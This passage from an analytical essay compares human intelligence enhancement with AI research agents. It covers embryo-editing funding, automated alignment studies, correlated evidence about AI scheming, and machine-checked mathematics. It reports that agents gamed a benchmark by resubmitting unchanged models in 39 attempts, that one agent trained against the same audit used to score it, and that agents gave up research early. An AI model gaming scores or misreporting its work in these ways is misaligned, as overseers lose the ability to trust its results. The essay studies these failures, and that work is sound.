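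He argues that the billions of people alive already provide the genetic data, and that laboratories can develop the remaining cell techniques quickly and test most of them on animals. He concludes that the genetic route probably doesn't need a full trial before use. This is hard to accept for very large gains, because none of those people is far outside the human range, so the first strongly enhanced children would be the trial. If doctors waited to see that one group of children was healthy after a modest increase before trying a larger one, each step would take perhaps ten years, which could delay the goal of 7 SDs until well after 2060.

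### Money and activity in 2026

Very little money goes to enhancement as a way to reduce the risk from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment, less than Colbourn wanted to pay Terence Tao for one year. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026) describes the projects that Benson-Tilsen, who advised on the grants, hoped to see. They include work on the chemical marks that embryos need, on handling whole chromosomes, and on tests that could detect a real increase in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen also runs the Berkeley Genomics Project, which he founded in late 2024 to argue for the technology.

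Commercial investors have put in more. Nucleus, which screens embryos for IQ, has raised about $32 million. Herasight offers the same kind of screening (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Both companies help parents choose between existing embryos, the method with the smallest gains. Preventive began work on embryo editing in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Sam Altman and Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong. Preventive and its rival Manhattan Genomics both say they aim only to prevent disease. Bootstrap Bio, co-founded by the superbabies co-author Chase Denecke, openly hoped to raise intelligence but has closed for lack of funds.

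The companies working on disease may unintentionally help enhancement, because the techniques are almost the same apart from the choice of genes. Benson-Tilsen counts on this overlap, and on parents' wish for healthy children, to attract scientists and money that a plan to save the world from AI would not. The law is a further obstacle. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia and China all prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress bars federal funding for any research on editing embryos.

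## What AI research agents show about ability, numbers and review

Scientists with greatly enhanced intelligence are decades away, but AI companies can already run thousands of copies of a research agent and replace it with a more capable one a few months later. The people who judge the results, and the rules they work under, change much more slowly. Agents therefore give an early indication of what happens when the number and ability of researchers rise while institutions stay as they are.

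### Known failures with a score

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested how well agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could train small open models to avoid ten familiar faults, one fault at a time. The faults included sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user, and prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in a document.

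Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and posted the score and code on a shared forum. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and they never saw the test questions.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the measure of success was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed:

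closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a model closed on each benchmark. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 give a mean of (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 0.34. If any share is zero, the mean is zero, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

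For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark that the agents were not trying to improve. The methods tested further worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the fault in automated conversations designed to provoke it.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

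The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, and there were about four human ideas per fault, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If both sides' ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the agents would usually win without being more capable, because the best of 150 random draws is about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four is about 1.03. This calculation assumes independent attempts, but the agents built on one another's code.

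The result is still important because it shows how far numbers can replace ability when a reliable score picks out the best attempt. The five agents also cost little, about $128 for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each, plus the cost of the processors, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

Organisation also affected the results of agents with the same ability. When the agents working on sycophancy could not read each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the difference.

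In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for the plan to have AI systems align their successors, though the agent had been trying to raise the score on that same audit.

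The paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Its tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Such agents also can't work on a fault that nobody has learned to measure.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. A monitor caught the cheating, but the agents did little to avoid detection.

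### Open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither question came with a score. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes to a table of data that could mislead a model. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and processors for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

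They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data sets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that the method it had been asked to find could not exist. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

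AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and over about fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. However, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way when given one of the projects. The team plans to test stronger models, which may do better.

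More attempts might make up for poor judgement, as they may have done in the study of known failures. If each run had a 2% chance of producing a good paper, 150 runs would very probably produce at least one, but somebody would have to find it. Kirgis and colleagues say that proper grading takes an expert on the question several days. Even at two days each, grading 150 papers would take 300 days. An AI reviewer could reduce the number that experts have to grade, but both papers in the study were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would recognise a good one.

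Ordinary peer review is not reliable enough to do the job either. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

### When many good results add up to a bad judgement

Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to combine all its research into one estimate of how likely the system is to be dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every result is sound, because the results may depend on the same assumption.

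The paper describes ten hypothetical studies that each suggest a new system is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each study's result is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 3^10 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

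Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the studies provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5% (0.1 × 0.5), nearly 3,000 times as high as before. An eleventh study based on the same theory would hardly change that figure, though a study that tested the theory itself could change it a great deal.

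Human researchers make this mistake too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and agreement among them was poor evidence that it existed. But the paper gives several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people overlook.
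- Agents make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under test what the test is for.
- Copies of one model share the same training, and so probably the same blind spots.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can read.
- Later arguments may use concepts that no person can follow.

In the study of known failures, 98% of the agents' methods on sycophancy used the same basic approach, which is some evidence of this similarity. The lack of variety did not seem to matter there, because a benchmark could show whether the approach worked. It would matter much more if the agents had to judge the approach themselves.

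### Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this problem by translating a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians launched First Proof, which challenged AI systems to solve ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems the organisers tried confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. OpenAI entered its own model and admitted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August it was publishing solutions to ten other problems with machine-checkable Lean versions, though Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many problems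 it had tried and failed to solve.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the error was in one paper and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problem, but a later news report credited outside experts.

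About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November, according to that later report, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Techno-Science had given the same figure in October, so either OpenAI had added few proofs since then or Infobae's figure was out of date. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs may contain serious errors.

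People also still have to check whether a result proved in Lean is new or important, and whether the accompanying paper describes the same argument. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, by the company's account, finding the solution took 88 hours and translating and checking it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

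Understanding the results is slower still. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Other mathematicians expect that understanding the whole collection could take months or years. At the end of October, OpenAI was withholding a 1,147-page proof about particle physics until a committee of five physicists was convinced it was correct.

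When results can be checked reliably, AI systems can produce many correct ones quickly, and the bottleneck becomes the number of people who can understand and use them. This would be great progress for alignment, because a company might be able to apply a correct method before everyone had understood it. But a computer can only confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement. If the statement is that a system will never take certain actions, people still have to decide whether those are the actions that matter. Colbourn's hope that one proof could solve alignment depends on people getting that statement right.

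### Faster work at one stage

Studies in 2026 found a similar limit at software companies, where far more code led to a much smaller rise in releases. We would expect this if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a team spends 30% of its time writing code and 70% deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole job takes 73% of the original time (70% + 3%), so the team can release about 37% more. Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only 43%.

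Skipping the review would raise the number of releases further, but that number would then be a poor measure of progress.

### A company with slower and less able staff

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider how much research would speed up if AI could do every stage. They start from the reverse case, asking how much a company would lose if its researchers were fewer, slower and less able. They compare three imaginary companies that try to improve AI algorithms.

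| Company | Researchers | Their ability | Working time | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Median at a leading AI company | 1 week | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Typical of a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | 1 year | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | Equal to the world's 100 best | 50 years | 200,000 |

All three have the same total computing power, 10 million processor-years. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one year.

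Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about five weeks, a tenth of its year, to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if losing that much labour slows research tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and their best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

They raise the ratio of staff numbers to the power of 0.7 for the smaller change in staff and 0.3 for the larger one, to account for duplicated work. Having five times fewer researchers therefore cuts the effective workforce by a factor of 3.1 (5^0.7), and having 50 times more raises it by a factor of 3.2 (50^0.3). When the difference in time is included, but not differences in ability, SlowCorp has about 155 times less effective labour than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more.

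In the multiplied form of the toy model, if a 155-fold loss of labour cuts progress to a tenth, the exponent on labour is about 0.46, so 160 times more labour makes progress about ten times as fast. The argument fails in the minimum form because, if computing power already limits NormalCorp, adding researchers achieves nothing, even though removing them can still do great harm. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it.

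They doubt that AI research is like this, because the field has coped with a more than ten-million-fold rise in computing power since about 2012. A commenter in the 2025 discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* replied that the scarce input may be experiments near the scale of the largest current models, and the number of those did not grow ten-million-fold. Another commenter pointed out that ideas often work on small models but fail on large ones. Greenblatt answered that a company could aim for a smaller model and run many more experiments at close to that model's full scale.

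The thought experiment also assumes that AI researchers match the best people in every respect and think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not match the best people on open questions. The companies also differ in the number, speed and ability of their researchers at once, so we cannot tell from the comparison which matters most. Greenblatt and Lifland do, however, think the quality of the best researchers matters more than that of the median researcher.

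### What carries over to people

Making many attempts at a measurable problem should help human researchers too, although they would revise their ideas more slowly than agents. A funder with a good benchmark therefore does not need a genius to make progress on it. At $1,200 each, 150 human ideas for one of the ten faults would cost $180,000, so the $5 million that Colbourn wanted to offer Terence Tao would pay for the same search on 27 faults.

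The shortage of reviewers would be less of a problem with human researchers, because a few hundred new ones would not produce 722 manuscripts in a day. They would also be less likely than copies of one model to share blind spots.

Some of the agents' failures are weak evidence about people. A scientist whose paper faced rejection probably wouldn't stop work with time and money left, or forget the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents managed time badly in part because they learned from human writing but work at a very different speed from people.

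It is less clear whether enhanced people would show the same gap between technical skill and judgement. The agents could run hundreds of experiments but gave up promising ideas after one weak test. Letting the model reason for longer improved their papers but did not fix this. If enhancement had the same effect on people, it would produce excellent technicians who still chose the wrong questions. That is less likely in people, whose mental abilities tend to rise together, than in AI systems, which companies train most heavily on tasks with a clear score. But Benson-Tilsen's worry that enhancement would raise IQ more than judgement still applies.
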